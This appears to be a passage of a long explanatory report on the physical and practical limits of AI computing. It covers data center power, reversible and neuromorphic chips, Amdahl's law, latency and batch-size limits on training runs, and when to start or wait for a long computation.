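The largest AI data center in November 2026 is New Carlisle, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, with about 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The ten-second run would need ten such sites. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that all AI data centers had a combined power capacity of about 30 gigawatts in late 2025, and that GPUs account for about 40% of a data center's power. At that share, 11 gigawatts of chips would need 27 gigawatts of total data center power.

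A single site could conceivably pass 11 gigawatts in 2029 if the record for site power keeps doubling every ten months, as it has since mid-2024. But its chips would still be far from the efficiency limit. At the Rubin site's efficiency, the same run takes 3.6 × 10^13 joules. Finishing it in ten seconds would require 1.4 billion Rubin GPUs and 3.6 terawatts, about the world's average electricity consumption. A site with New Carlisle's power and Rubin's efficiency would need almost ten hours.

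These figures assume that the chips run at peak speed and that every operation uses 4-bit numbers, but developers usually do at least part of the training at higher precision. If the whole run needed 16-bit numbers, it would take sixteen times as much energy at the limit, which means 170 gigawatts for ten seconds or 11 gigawatts for almost three minutes. Delays in moving data between so many chips would also limit how short the run could be.

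### Reversible computing

Landauer's minimum applies only to erasing information, and a computer doesn't have to erase any. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025) describes how Charles Bennett worked this out in 1973. The computer runs a calculation forward, copies the result and then runs the calculation backward. This returns its memory to its original blank state, so there is nothing left to erase, but it takes twice as long.

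Reversible computing also takes a lot of memory, because the computer has to keep its intermediate states until it runs backward. With less memory, it has to recompute some of them. *Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing* (Thumann and Soloveichik, 2026) treats a computation as a chain of saved states. A computer with room for 8 of them can run at most 128 steps without erasing anything, and Bennett's method takes 2,187 moves to do it, about 17 times the number of steps. Room for one more state doubles the maximum number of steps but nearly triples the number of moves.

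Thumann and Soloveichik show that it is often better to erase occasionally. Suppose that erasing a state takes eight times as much energy as a reversible move, and that the memory holds four states. In a long computation, the best schedule makes nine reversible moves and one erasure for every four steps of progress, which takes as much energy as 17 reversible moves. Erasing every old state immediately would take as much as 36. The best schedule therefore uses about half the energy, but the computer makes more than twice as many moves.

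So far this concerns only the energy of erasing, which is a tiny part of what chips use today. Thornton explains why reversible logic could save much more. An ordinary circuit connects each wire to a supply at full voltage and later dumps the charge, so it loses ½CV² each time, where C is the capacitance and V the voltage. If the supply voltage instead rises gradually over a time t, the loss is

E = (RC/t) × CV²

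where R is the resistance of the path. The charge then flows back into the supply when the voltage falls again. Engineers call this adiabatic switching. It works only if the circuit still has the information it needs to send the charge back along the right path. A gate that has erased its input has no such path, and it loses energy on the scale of CV², a million times Landauer's minimum.

Taking twice as long over each operation halves this loss, but leakage adds up over time and eventually cancels the benefit of going slower. Hannah Earley, who co-founded the British startup Vaire Computing, told FirstPrinciples that halving the clock rate cuts the energy by a factor of four. She evidently means power, since the chip does half as many operations per second and each uses half the energy. Two such chips together do as many operations per second as the original, with half its power.

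The electricity savings therefore have to cover the cost of the extra chips. At the prices given earlier, replacing one H100 with two half-speed chips would save $1,500 of electricity over five years, but the extra chip would cost $30,000. Running chips slowly saves money only when they cost less than the electricity they use, which could happen if chips keep getting cheaper after their efficiency stops improving. Most adiabatic designs also carry each signal on a pair of wires, which roughly doubles the number of devices. Replacing fast chips with a larger number of slow ones suits parallel work such as AI training.

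Vaire has built a test chip called Ice River, which combines reversible logic with a resonator, a power supply that recycles charge. In an August 2025 test, it used about 30% less energy than an ordinary chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. That is a 1.4-fold gain in efficiency, about as much as leading AI chips gain every year. Vaire made its first chip with an old 22-nanometer process and kept the logic simple on purpose, Earley told eeNews Europe in *Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit to recycle 50% of energy*. The analyst Peddie, in *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips*, calls Vaire's early chips a proof of concept rather than a commercial product.

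Larger savings may be possible. *Scaling up Reversible Logic with HKI Superconducting Inductors* (2025) estimates that power could fall by a factor of 10 to 1,000. But the power supply usually needs an inductor, a coil that stores energy, and engineers can't shrink inductors the way they shrink transistors. The paper proposes a superconducting replacement, but it works only at very low temperatures. Vaire's resonator is 34 micrometers across, and about 118,000 of a Blackwell chip's transistors would fit in the same area. *ZettaLith* (2025), a design study for a very large AI machine, describes the resonator as too big for a dense chip. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) also predicts that converting an ordinary design to reversible gates will make the chip larger.

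Engineers also have few tools for such conversions. Thornton wrote one because he found none designed to minimize energy. He expects adiabatic circuits to be useful for repetitive work rather than in general-purpose processors.

### Brain-like chips and cold chips

Neuromorphic chips imitate some features of the brain. They place memory next to the processing circuits, and many communicate through short pulses, sent only when there is information to transmit. Some research chips also compute inside the memory, using continuous electrical quantities instead of digital bits. This approach aims to reduce the energy used to move data. The silicon limit does not cover these research chips, because Ho and colleagues excluded analog chips and computing in memory.

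So far, neuromorphic and analog chips have only a small advantage. Katti and colleagues list 15 trillion operations per joule for Intel's Loihi 2, 6.4 trillion for SpiNNaker2 and up to 9.8 trillion for IBM's analog chip HERMES, compared with 5.65 trillion for the H100. The Rubin site's specifications imply 7 trillion 8-bit operations per joule, so Loihi 2 is ahead by about one doubling. Even that lead is doubtful, because "operation" doesn't mean the same thing for all these chips.

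Katti and colleagues expect neuromorphic chips to be used first in robots and sensors, running AI models that developers have trained on ordinary hardware. Networks that communicate in pulses are hard to train, and the memory cells of analog chips vary too much. Katti and colleagues also cite an energy floor of around 100 femtojoules per operation for conventional chips, with Ho and colleagues as one of their sources. But the limit Ho and colleagues give is about 470 times lower, and the Rubin site's 4-bit rating of 71 femtojoules per operation is already below the supposed floor.

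Cooling a computer lowers Landauer's minimum, which is proportional to temperature, but even an ideal refrigerator uses as much energy as the cooling saves. Going from room temperature (300 K) to that of liquid nitrogen (77 K) reduces the minimum by a factor of about 3.9. The ideal refrigerator then uses 2.9 joules to move each joule of heat from 77 K back to the room, which brings the total to 3.9 joules for every joule the computer uses.

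Ordinary chips could still benefit from cooling, because they use far more energy than Landauer's minimum and because a lower temperature allows a lower voltage. If the voltage could fall in proportion to the temperature, the energy per switch would fall by a factor of 15, though the energy needed to run an ideal refrigerator would reduce the overall saving to a factor of four. Real refrigerators need several times as much energy as ideal ones, which might eliminate the saving.

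Superconducting circuits have to be much colder still. *Momentum-Driven Reversible Logic Accelerates Efficient Irreversible Universal Computation* (2026) cites an experimental adder that loses 24 kT in each junction, the superconducting counterpart of a transistor. With the energy used by an ideal refrigerator in a 300 K room included, the loss is 10^-19 joules, however cold the circuit is. That is about a thousandth of what today's most efficient gates use, but close to the 1.7 × 10^-19 joules in the middle of the range for future silicon switches. Cold circuits could therefore use far less energy than today's chips, but not far less than the best possible silicon.

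Chen and colleagues, from universities and companies including NVIDIA and Google, set a goal of making AI 1,000 times as efficient in ten years by combining approaches. At current rates, hardware progress would give a factor of between 13 and 32 in that time. Better algorithms would have to supply the remaining factor of 30 to 80, unless one of these alternatives matured very quickly.

### The ultimate limits

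In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated the physical limits on the speed of any computer. The maximum number of operations per second is proportional to the energy the computer contains. For a kilogram of matter converted entirely to energy, the maximum is about 5 × 10^50 operations per second. Such a computer would have a temperature of about a billion degrees, and nobody knows how to build or control one. Reaching that speed from a chip that performs 10^15 FLOP/s would take about 119 doublings, or about 240 years at one doubling every two years. A forecast for the next fifty years can ignore this limit, because the efficiency of silicon and the price of electricity would stop the extrapolation much earlier.

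## Why a faster machine may not finish an experiment sooner

A machine can do more work per second without finishing any one task sooner. If one chip trains a small neural network in a day, a thousand chips can train a thousand such networks in a day, but they probably can't train one network in a minute and a half. Engineers call work per second throughput and the wait for a single result latency. Most of the growth rates given so far describe throughput, and higher throughput doesn't speed up steps that must run one after another.

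### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share. Let s be the fraction of the running time on one processor that goes to serial steps, and let N processors divide the rest equally. Then

speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / N)

As the number of processors, N, grows, the speedup approaches 1/s, where s is the fraction of the computation that must run in sequence at unchanged speed. If that fraction is 0.1% of a year-long computation, the speedup can't exceed 1,000, and the computation will take almost nine hours however many processors the experimenter adds. With 1,000 processors it takes 17.5 hours, and adding another 999,000 saves less than nine hours more.

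Faster processors would shorten the serial part too, but their speed now grows slowly. At 5% a year, the rate Dally gave in 2012, the serial part would shrink from nine hours to about 46 minutes in fifty years. If the parallel part kept doubling in speed every two years, it would take about a second by then. The whole computation would finish in seconds only if its serial steps took no more than about a minute today.

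### Gustafson's reply

Amdahl's argument made many people skeptical of machines with large numbers of processors. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, answered them with results from Sandia National Laboratories, where his group had run three physics simulations on 1,024 processors. Serial work took 0.4% to 0.8% of the time, for which Amdahl's formula gives speedups of about 110 to 200, but the group reported 1,016 to 1,021.

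The group had enlarged the simulations to suit the machine. Gustafson argued that people do this whenever they get a bigger computer: they choose a finer grid or add detail, and wait about as long as before. The parallel work grows with the problem, while serial work such as loading the program stays roughly the same. If s′ is the serial share of the time on the parallel machine, then

scaled speedup = s′ + (1 − s′) × N

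The two formulas are compatible. Gustafson's percentages are shares of the time on 1,024 processors, whereas Amdahl's s is a share of the time on one. A single processor would take about a thousand times as long on the enlarged problem, so serial work would be 0.0004% of its time instead of 0.4%. With this figure, Amdahl's formula also gives a speedup of 1,020. The group's technical paper, *Development of parallel methods for a 1024-processor hypercube*, reports that the machine was 502 to 637 times as fast as one processor on problems of a fixed size.

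Enlarging a problem can also lengthen its serial part. *Speeding Up Parallel Processing* (1988) warns that the work in many scientific problems grows faster than the problem. For example, halving the grid spacing in a three-dimensional simulation gives eight times as many cells and usually requires twice as many time steps. The time steps must run one after another, so the run takes twice as long even with eight times as many processors.

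Gustafson's reply applies to AI experiments that benefit from doing more work in parallel. A researcher can test a model on more questions, repeat a training run with different random starting points, or put more organisms into each generation of simulated evolution. The reply doesn't apply when the researcher wants more generations or wants a particular training run to finish sooner.

### One update after another

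Training an AI model takes a long series of updates, as in the rerun of the 1989 digit-reading network. Each update changes the parameters slightly to reduce the errors on a batch of examples, and the next update has to start from the changed parameters. If each update takes at least one millisecond on any machine, a run of one million updates takes at least 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, however fast the machine is.

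Each update takes a minimum amount of time because its steps must run in order. A language model consists of layers, each of which needs the output of the one before, and an update goes through all the layers forward and then backward. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, count two matrix multiplications (multiplications of tables of numbers) per layer in each direction. They allow 9 microseconds for each, to cover the delays in starting a calculation on a chip and exchanging results with other chips. A model with 100 layers then needs at least 3.6 milliseconds per update, so a million updates take at least an hour. These delays hardly matter today, because one multiplication in a large training run typically keeps a chip busy for 1 to 10 milliseconds.

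Suppose an AI company wanted to finish a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in ten seconds. Developers often use about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of training data per parameter. At that ratio, the run would train about 2 trillion parameters on 41 trillion tokens. With 4 million tokens per batch, it would need 10 million updates, which would take at least ten hours even with more chips and power.

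### Larger batches

Developers can shorten the chain of updates by putting more examples into each batch. An update based on a few examples is noisy, because those examples may be unrepresentative. Averaging over more examples reduces the noise and allows a larger step. As long as noise is the main source of error in the updates, doubling the batch halves the number of updates needed without changing the total amount of data. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2017 experiment in which a batch 32 times as large cut the training time of an image-recognition model from 29 hours on 8 GPUs to one hour on 256, with the same accuracy.

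This stops working once the average is nearly exact, since further examples then barely change the direction of the step. Li and colleagues use a formula that McCandlish and colleagues proposed in 2018:

updates = minimum × (1 + critical batch size / batch size)

The table shows the number of updates and the amount of processed data that the formula implies for the run. The amount of data determines the run's cost.

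| Batch size ÷ critical batch size | Updates ÷ minimum | Data ÷ minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 101 |

Once a batch reaches the critical size, enlarging it further can at most halve the number of updates, and the total computation needed rises steeply. *Power Lines* (2025) also describes a minimum number of updates that training needs at any batch size. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) warns that the largest batch the hardware can handle may therefore be the wrong choice.

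The critical batch size for the biggest models remains uncertain. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the critical batch size directly for two language models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They took copies saved at various points in training, trained each for another 2 billion tokens at several batch sizes, and looked for the largest batch that did not make the model noticeably worse. For both models, that size was near zero at the start of training, rose quickly and leveled off at about 17 million tokens. By starting with small batches and enlarging them twice, they trained the smaller model with 43% fewer updates and slightly better results.

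Other researchers found that the critical size keeps growing with the amount of training data, in proportion to tokens^0.47. *Power Lines* cites this result for a model with 302 million parameters, and Merrill and colleagues say it is unclear whether their curve would produce such a law. For the 41-trillion-token run, the growth law gives a critical size of roughly 50 million tokens and a minimum time of just under an hour, compared with 2.4 hours for a batch of 17 million tokens. Both figures are extrapolated from models hundreds or thousands of times smaller.

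Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the scores its own answers receive, adds another series of steps that must run in order. The model must generate answers before it can learn from them, and it generates each token from the tokens before it. At 9 microseconds per multiplication, a model with 100 layers needs almost half a minute to write a 16,000-token answer. Software can hide part of this wait by generating answers and training at the same time.

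Li and colleagues trained a language model on mathematics problems in this way, with eight answers per problem. Learning per answer stayed about the same for batches of 64 to 1,024 problems and fell at 2,048 and 4,096. Within the useful range, larger batches reduced the time needed to reach a target score by up to 29% on the same hardware. This required adjusting the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. When they doubled the batch without adjusting the learning rate, the model needed 67% more answers and took longer.

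### Moving data inside and between chips

Fetching numbers from memory takes time as well as energy. An H100 can do about 10^15 multiplications and additions per second on 8-bit numbers, but its main memory transfers only 3.35 × 10^12 bytes per second. To run at full speed, the chip has to do about 300 multiplications for every byte it transfers.

Large tables of numbers help keep a chip busy. Multiplying two tables with d rows and d columns takes d³ multiplications but moves only about 3d² numbers to or from memory, so larger tables give the chip more work for each number moved. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that d has to be about 900 to keep an H100 fully busy. When developers divide a training run among more chips, each chip gets smaller tables, and eventually it spends most of its time waiting for memory.

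The chips also have to exchange data. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* describes the main ways to divide the work. Developers can give each chip different examples and combine the results only once per update. They can give each chip different layers and pass results from chip to chip, but some chips then sit idle at the start and end of a batch. They can also split each table among several chips, which then have to communicate after every one or two multiplications. The developers of Falcon-180B, a language model, combined all three methods to divide the work 64 × 8 × 8 ways among 4,096 chips.

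Memory has improved much more slowly than arithmetic. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the memory size and bandwidth (the amount of data memory can transfer per second) of NVIDIA's data center chips double every 3.3 to 3.4 years, while the speed of 16-bit arithmetic doubles every 1.43 years. After another ten years at these rates, arithmetic would be 127 times as fast, but memory bandwidth would be only 7.7 times as high. A chip would then need tables with about 15,000 rows and columns, instead of 900, to stay fully busy. Gustafson's strategy would also be limited, because an enlarged problem has to fit into memory, which would have grown only eightfold. The gap may widen more slowly than this, because the arithmetic trend includes the jump from introducing tensor cores.

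The usual price-performance forecasts are far too optimistic for an experiment that spends its time waiting for data from memory. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory bandwidth per dollar grew by at most 7.8% a year, before adjusting for inflation. At that rate, it would double about every nine years and grow 43-fold in fifty years.

### The limit near 2 × 10^28 FLOP

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph combined these constraints in a simulation of very large training runs. They estimated that three-month runs become inefficient beyond about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, meaning that each chip achieves less than 80% of the speed it could sustain on its own. A company could still train larger models, but it would get less computing from each additional chip.

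The estimate assumes H100 chips in groups of eight, with fast links within each group and slower ones between groups. Every parameter is used for every token, and developers train on 20 tokens per parameter. Larger runs use deeper models and bigger batches, which start at about 4 million tokens and grow with the sixth root of the run's size. The estimate is optimistic in that it ignores chip failures.

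Latency imposes a separate limit of about 2 × 10^31 FLOP on a three-month training run. In that time, a 100-layer model that needs 3.6 milliseconds per update can make about 2.2 billion updates. At 4 million tokens per batch, that is enough data to train a model with roughly 400 trillion parameters. Buying more chips doesn't raise this limit, and Epoch AI reports that latency has improved more slowly than any other relevant measure of hardware since 2017. Latency also has a physical minimum, since light takes a microsecond to cross a 300-meter building.

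The limits depend heavily on the assumptions. Both grow with the square of the batch size divided by the number of layers, so doubling the batch without adding layers would quadruple them. The table shows how changing one or two assumptions moves the efficiency limit.

| Change to the assumptions | Efficiency limit for a three-month run |
|---|---|
| None | 2 × 10^28 FLOP |
| All delays ten times shorter | 1 × 10^29 |
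| Fast links between all chips | 4 × 10^29 |
| Shorter delays and fast links together | 5 × 10^31 |
| Batch size grows as tokens^0.47 | 3 × 10^30 |
| Batch size grows as FLOP^0.33 | 3 × 10^33 |

The tokens^0.47 law appeared days before the estimate, and it alone raises the limit more than a hundredfold. Merrill and colleagues later measured a batch size of 17 million tokens, four times the one Erdil and Schneider-Joseph started from. These results suggest that 2 × 10^28 is too low, but nobody has published such measurements for models anywhere near that size.

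NVIDIA has since introduced racks that use its fast links to connect 72 chips instead of eight, which should raise the limit. But speeding up arithmetic more than memory and links lowers it, which is why the H100's limit is below the 3 × 10^28 FLOP of its predecessor, the A100.

Epoch AI expected companies to reach the limit in about three years. The largest known run at the time was 5 × 10^25 FLOP and runs were growing four- to fivefold a year, but those figures give about four years, or late 2028. For larger runs, cost may stop companies first. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that 10^30 FLOP would have cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices.

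A shorter deadline lowers both limits in proportion to the square of the time allowed. With the same hardware, batch size and depth, a one-day run would become inefficient beyond about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly the size of the largest runs of 2022. Data movement can therefore be a problem for much smaller experiments if the result is needed quickly.

### Experiments that wait for the outside world

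A robot that takes ten seconds to pick up an object needs 116 days to make a million attempts. A hundred robots would need just over a day, but the experimenter has to buy and maintain them, and cheaper chips reduce only part of that cost. Training in a simulator avoids the wait, although someone still has to test on real robots whether the simulator was accurate.

Faster computers often can't speed up studies of people. An experiment on whether an AI tutor helps students over a school year takes a school year. Adding participants makes the result more precise but doesn't produce it sooner. Testing an AI system's predictions of next year's events also requires waiting to see what happens.

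Amdahl's law also applies to laboratory work, where the laboratory is the part that faster computers don't speed up. Suppose an AI system takes one day to design a set of molecules, and chemists take nine days to make and test them. An infinitely fast computer would shorten each round from ten days to nine, so ten rounds would still take three months. More computing could reduce the number of rounds if the system chose its tests better or the laboratory tested more molecules at once.

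### A checklist

An experimenter can estimate the possible gain in four steps:

1. Add up the time spent waiting for people, equipment or events. Faster computers don't shorten it.
2. Find the longest chain of serial steps and multiply their number by the shortest time one step can take. At one millisecond per step, an experiment that has to finish in ten seconds can have at most 10,000 steps in a row.
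3. Check whether the chips would spend their time on arithmetic or on moving data. If it is the latter, use the growth rate of memory bandwidth or of the links between chips.
4. Decide whether a larger experiment, or many copies of it, would be useful even if each took as long as before.

The table sorts some examples by the result, assuming that the experimenter can get enough chips and power.

| Likely gain | Examples |
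|---|---|
| Could shrink from a year to seconds | Testing a trained model on billions of separate images; checking a huge list of short candidate programs; training millions of tiny networks for a few thousand updates each |
| Becomes cheaper or more numerous, but still takes minutes, hours or longer | Training a large language model; reinforcement learning with long answers; simulating a million generations of evolution |
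| Gains little | Learning on a fixed number of real robots; a year-long study of students; repeated rounds of laboratory tests |

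## Deciding whether to start a long computation now or wait

If a computation would run faster on better hardware, an experimenter who waits to buy a faster machine may finish before one who starts today, since the one who starts today usually stays on the same machine. According to the Simons Foundation's *A Reckoning for Moore's Law* (2020), computational scientists before 2000 only had to wait two years for a computer more than twice as fast.

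### The 1999 calculation

*The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, 1999) calculates when it is better to wait before starting a long computation. The paper is partly a joke, and calls waiting "slacking", but its mathematics is sound. The calculation assumes that a researcher spends a fixed sum on one machine and keeps it until the job is done, and that the speed this sum buys doubles every 18 months.

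Let N be the number of months the job takes on today's hardware, d the doubling time in months, and s the number of months the researcher waits before buying. Then

finishing time = s + N × 2^(−s/d)

Waiting increases the first term and shrinks the second. With a doubling time of 18 months, hardware gets about 1/26 faster each month, so the first month of waiting shortens the computation by about N/26 months. For a 26-month job that is one month, and the researcher gains nothing. A shorter job finishes soonest if the researcher starts at once, and a longer one finishes sooner after a wait. The threshold is the critical run length:

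critical run length = d / ln 2

As hardware improves, the job gets shorter, and each further month of waiting saves less. Once the job would take 26 months, it is time to start. The best wait is therefore the time that better hardware needs to cut the job from N months to the critical run length:

best wait = (d / ln 2) × ln(N ln 2 / d)

For a job that would run for ten years on today's machine, N is 120 months. The best wait is 26 × ln(120/26), or about 40 months. By then a machine at the same price is 4.6 times as fast and finishes the job in 26 months. The total is 66 months instead of 120.

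The exact starting date matters little. Waiting 30 or 52 months instead of 40 delays the result by only two or three months. A researcher could wait almost 119 months, run the job in about five weeks and finish at the same time as someone who started immediately.

In *Simulations*, Frenkel derives the same threshold from a race between two research groups, one that starts immediately and one that waits for a faster computer. He stresses that the threshold applies to elapsed time, not processor time. A job of 1,000 processor-years takes only a year on 1,000 processors, so a group that has them should start immediately.

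### The threshold at other growth rates

Doubling every 18 months means growth of 59% a year, faster than any of the recent price-performance growth rates given earlier. For other rates, the critical run length in years is 1 / ln(1 + growth rate), with the rate written as a fraction.

| Growth per year | Critical run length | Best wait for a ten-year job | Job finishes after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59% | 26 months | 40 months | 66 months |
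| 49% (Epoch's measurement for 2023–2025) | 30 months | 42 months | 72 months |
| 41% | 35 months | 43 months | 78 months |
| 35% | 40 months | 44 months | 84 months |
| 20% | 66 months | 40 months | 105 months |
| 7.8% (memory bandwidth per dollar) | 13 years | None | 120 months |
| 5% (single processors in 2012) | 20 years | None | 120 months |

For growth between 20% and 59%, the best wait for this job stays between 40 and 44 months. Slower growth makes each month of waiting less valuable, but the job also takes longer to shrink to the critical length, and these two effects nearly cancel. The growth rate mainly affects how much time the wait saves, which is 54 months at 59% growth and 15 months at 20%.

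A researcher who applies the rule to the wrong kind of hardware can lose most of that benefit. Suppose someone with a ten-year job for a single processor had followed the 18-month rule in 2003 and waited 40 months. Single-processor performance grew by about 15% a year on average from 2003 to 2020. At that pace, the job would have needed 76 months after the wait, so waiting would have saved less than four months.

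### Training toward a deadline

In *The longest training run*, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) applied similar reasoning to AI. They fixed the deadline and asked when a developer should buy chips to get the most computation done before it, whereas Gottbrath and colleagues fixed the size of the job and looked for the earliest finish.

Let g be the continuous growth rate of price-performance, which is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. A developer who buys chips at time S and runs them until the deadline T gets an amount of computation proportional to

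e^(gS) × (T − S)

Buying slightly later gets better chips but leaves less time to use them. The gain and the loss balance when T − S equals 1/g, so the run should last 1/g. This is the critical run length, which is also how long the run takes in the 1999 calculation if the researcher waits for the best moment to start.

Epoch estimated at the time that hardware price-performance was doubling every 2.46 years. At that rate, g is 0.281 and the ideal run lasts 3.6 years. But a developer who waits may also get better algorithms and a larger budget, and each of these adds to g and shortens the ideal run.

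| What improves while the developer waits | Longest sensible run |
|---|---|
| Hardware | 3.6 years |
| Hardware and algorithms | 1.2 years |
| Hardware and budget | 9.1 months |
| Hardware, algorithms and budget | 6.5 months |
| The same, if the developer adds new chips during the run | 10.2 months |

A developer that can add chips during the run no longer has to wait for a larger budget before starting, because it can buy more chips as new money arrives. Better algorithms remain a reason to wait if the developer has to choose the training method at the start. Sevilla and colleagues added this last case in May 2026.

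In a 2025 update, Epoch AI used yearly growth factors of 1.35 for hardware and 3 for algorithms. Their product is 4.05, so g is ln 4.05, or 1.40, and the longest sensible run is 8.6 months, with a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Most of the growth comes from algorithms, and with hardware growth alone the longest sensible run would be 40 months.

The update also covers 38 large language models released since 2020, each among the five largest at the time. Their training times grew by a factor of 1.4 a year. If this continues, the longest runs will reach the 8.6-month limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so growth would slow once runs reached that limit, unless developers used more chips at once. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach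 their limits* uses a looser limit of one year and projects that leading runs will reach it around 2029, with an interval from 2026 to 2036.

Running slightly longer than the ideal length loses little effective compute. In this model, a run that lasts x times the ideal length gets x × e^(1 − x) of the maximum effective compute. If the ideal is 8.6 months, a one-year run still gets 94%, and a three-month run gets 67%.

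### Run lengths reported in 2026

If Epoch's trend continues, the longest training runs should last about seven months by late 2026. Leading companies seldom publish how long their runs take. The blog post *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs* describes their pretraining (the first and largest stage of training, on general text) only as "multi-month", and its author warns that parts of the post are speculation.

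Smaller developers report much shorter runs. *Sumi* (2026) reports 35,776 chip-hours of pretraining on 288 H100s, or about five days. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports 23 days on up to 512 A100s. *SHARE* (2026), which describes a family of language models for the humanities and social sciences, reports 27 days on eight A100s for a model with 4 billion parameters. Training of the larger SHARE model was 15% complete after 16 days of computing and would take another three months at the same average pace.

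None of these runs comes near 8.6 months. They are weak evidence about the largest models, though, which need far more computation.

### A test on past runs

In 2023 a participant in a mentorship program with Epoch's researchers tested the model on past training runs. Only 95 of the 746 runs had usable records, and most of the rest were missing the run length. The longest of the 95, in 2019, took six months. This contradicted the strictest version of the limit, then 5.4 months, but was consistent with the other versions.

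The data did not support the reasoning behind the limit. On average, developers used chips that were 2.5 years out of date, so they got about half the performance per dollar they could have had. For runs above 10^20 FLOP, the chips were three years old on average. If developers traded run length against hardware quality, shorter runs should have used better chips than longer runs from the same year, because their developers would have waited longer before buying. The data showed no such relationship, except possibly in 2016, which had only four runs.

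Most developers never faced this choice. New chips come out every one to two years, and most runs are shorter than that, so starting somewhat later would not have given them a better chip. People associated with EleutherAI, a group that develops open language models, also said that jumps in hardware were too unpredictable to plan around.

Epoch replied that the argument still gives a good upper limit of about a year on training runs, as long as hardware and algorithms keep improving at recent rates. Developers mostly weigh what further training adds to a model against the attention and market share they lose by releasing it late. The pressure to release early makes runs shorter than they would be if developers cared only about computation per dollar, which is consistent with an upper limit.

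The reply is logically sound, but it leaves the limit almost untested. If commercial pressure keeps runs short anyway, short runs are no evidence that developers are responding to better hardware. A two-year run at a leading company would be evidence against the limit, but nobody has reported one.

Some AI developers still use older chips than others. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 400 billion parameters trained on B300 chips, which were new at the time. EngGPT2's developers used the A100, a chip from 2020.

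### When progress is uneven

Both calculations assume smooth progress, but the rate has changed sharply. The critical run length is 17 years at the 6% a year that Epoch found until mid-2024, and 17 months at the yearly doubling that followed.

An experimenter who knows what is about to go on sale can do without a growth rate. If a chip r times as fast will be available at the same price in t months, waiting for it pays when t + N/r is less than N, or

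N > t × r / (r − 1)

For a chip twice as fast in 12 months, waiting pays if the job would take more than 24 months today.

Progress in training is uneven too. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models, a measure of how badly they predict the next token. It fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and is now below 0.8. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that it has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025. This doesn't translate directly into a new value of g, because both larger training runs and better algorithms lower perplexity. But a developer who used the old trend to plan a long run in 2025 would have badly underestimated competing models.

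One improvement in algorithms can also match many years of hardware progress. The AI startup Magic claims in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) to match DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open model, with about a fiftieth of the computation. Hardware that improves 35% a year would take 13 years to provide a factor of 50. Magic's self-reported result concerns how well the model predicts text, and the gain may not carry over fully to useful work.

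Sevilla and colleagues think uncertainty favors shorter runs, because a developer partway through a long run has already committed the money. Waiting is also risky. Someone who expects hardware to improve by 49% a year might wait 42 months to start a job that would take ten years if started now. If hardware actually improves by 10% a year, they will finish about eight months later than if they had started immediately.

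### Renting instead of buying

A developer who buys chips for a single run pays the full price however short the run is, so it makes sense to buy early enough to use them for a while. A renter, however, pays the same for 100 chips for one day as for one chip for 100 days. If the work splits well across chips, the renter does best to wait until shortly before the deadline and then use many chips at once. Sevilla and colleagues therefore expect their model not to apply to renters who need only a small part of the available capacity.

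Waiting saves a renter money rather than time. EngGPT2's developers estimate that its whole training took about 250,000 chip-hours and cost about €500,000, assuming €2 per hour. If the computing power that a euro rents grew by 35% a year, in line with hardware improvement, the same training would cost about €370,000 after a year's wait. The developers would have to decide whether having the model a year earlier is worth the extra €130,000.

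Many buyers are in a similar position, because they can use their chips for other work after the run or sell them. A short run then costs them only the value the chips lose during it. This is another reason companies that own chips don't stretch a run to the length that is optimal in the model.

### Early results and upgrades

The 1999 formula is based only on the finishing date, but a long computation often produces something useful along the way. In the ten-year example, a researcher who waits 40 months doesn't catch up with one who starts at once until month 51, when both have done 42% of the work. If the first 40% of a simulation would answer the question, waiting 40 months would delay the answer. *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs* suggests that AI companies may also use unfinished work, releasing a model from a partly finished pretraining run once it beats the model from their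 last complete run.

The researcher may also be able to move the job to a faster machine halfway through. The table compares the options for the ten-year job, assuming a doubling time of 18 months.

| Plan | What the researcher pays for | Job finishes after |
|---|---|---|
| Start now and keep the machine | One machine | 120 months |
| Wait 40 months, then start | One machine | 66 months |
| Start now and replace the machine after 37 months | Two machines | 57 months |
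| Start now and always rent the newest machine at the same monthly price | 45 months of rent | 45 months |

A project with a fixed hardware budget gets more computation by spending it all at the best moment than by splitting it between an early machine and a later one. But funding that arrives year by year, as many research grants do, favors starting now and upgrading later.

Researchers already move jobs this way. SHARE's developers started training their larger model on eight A100s and continued on 20 H100s under a second grant. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) reports moving two small models to faster chips partway through training because time was short. Both teams switched within weeks because they gained access to better chips, not because new ones had come out.

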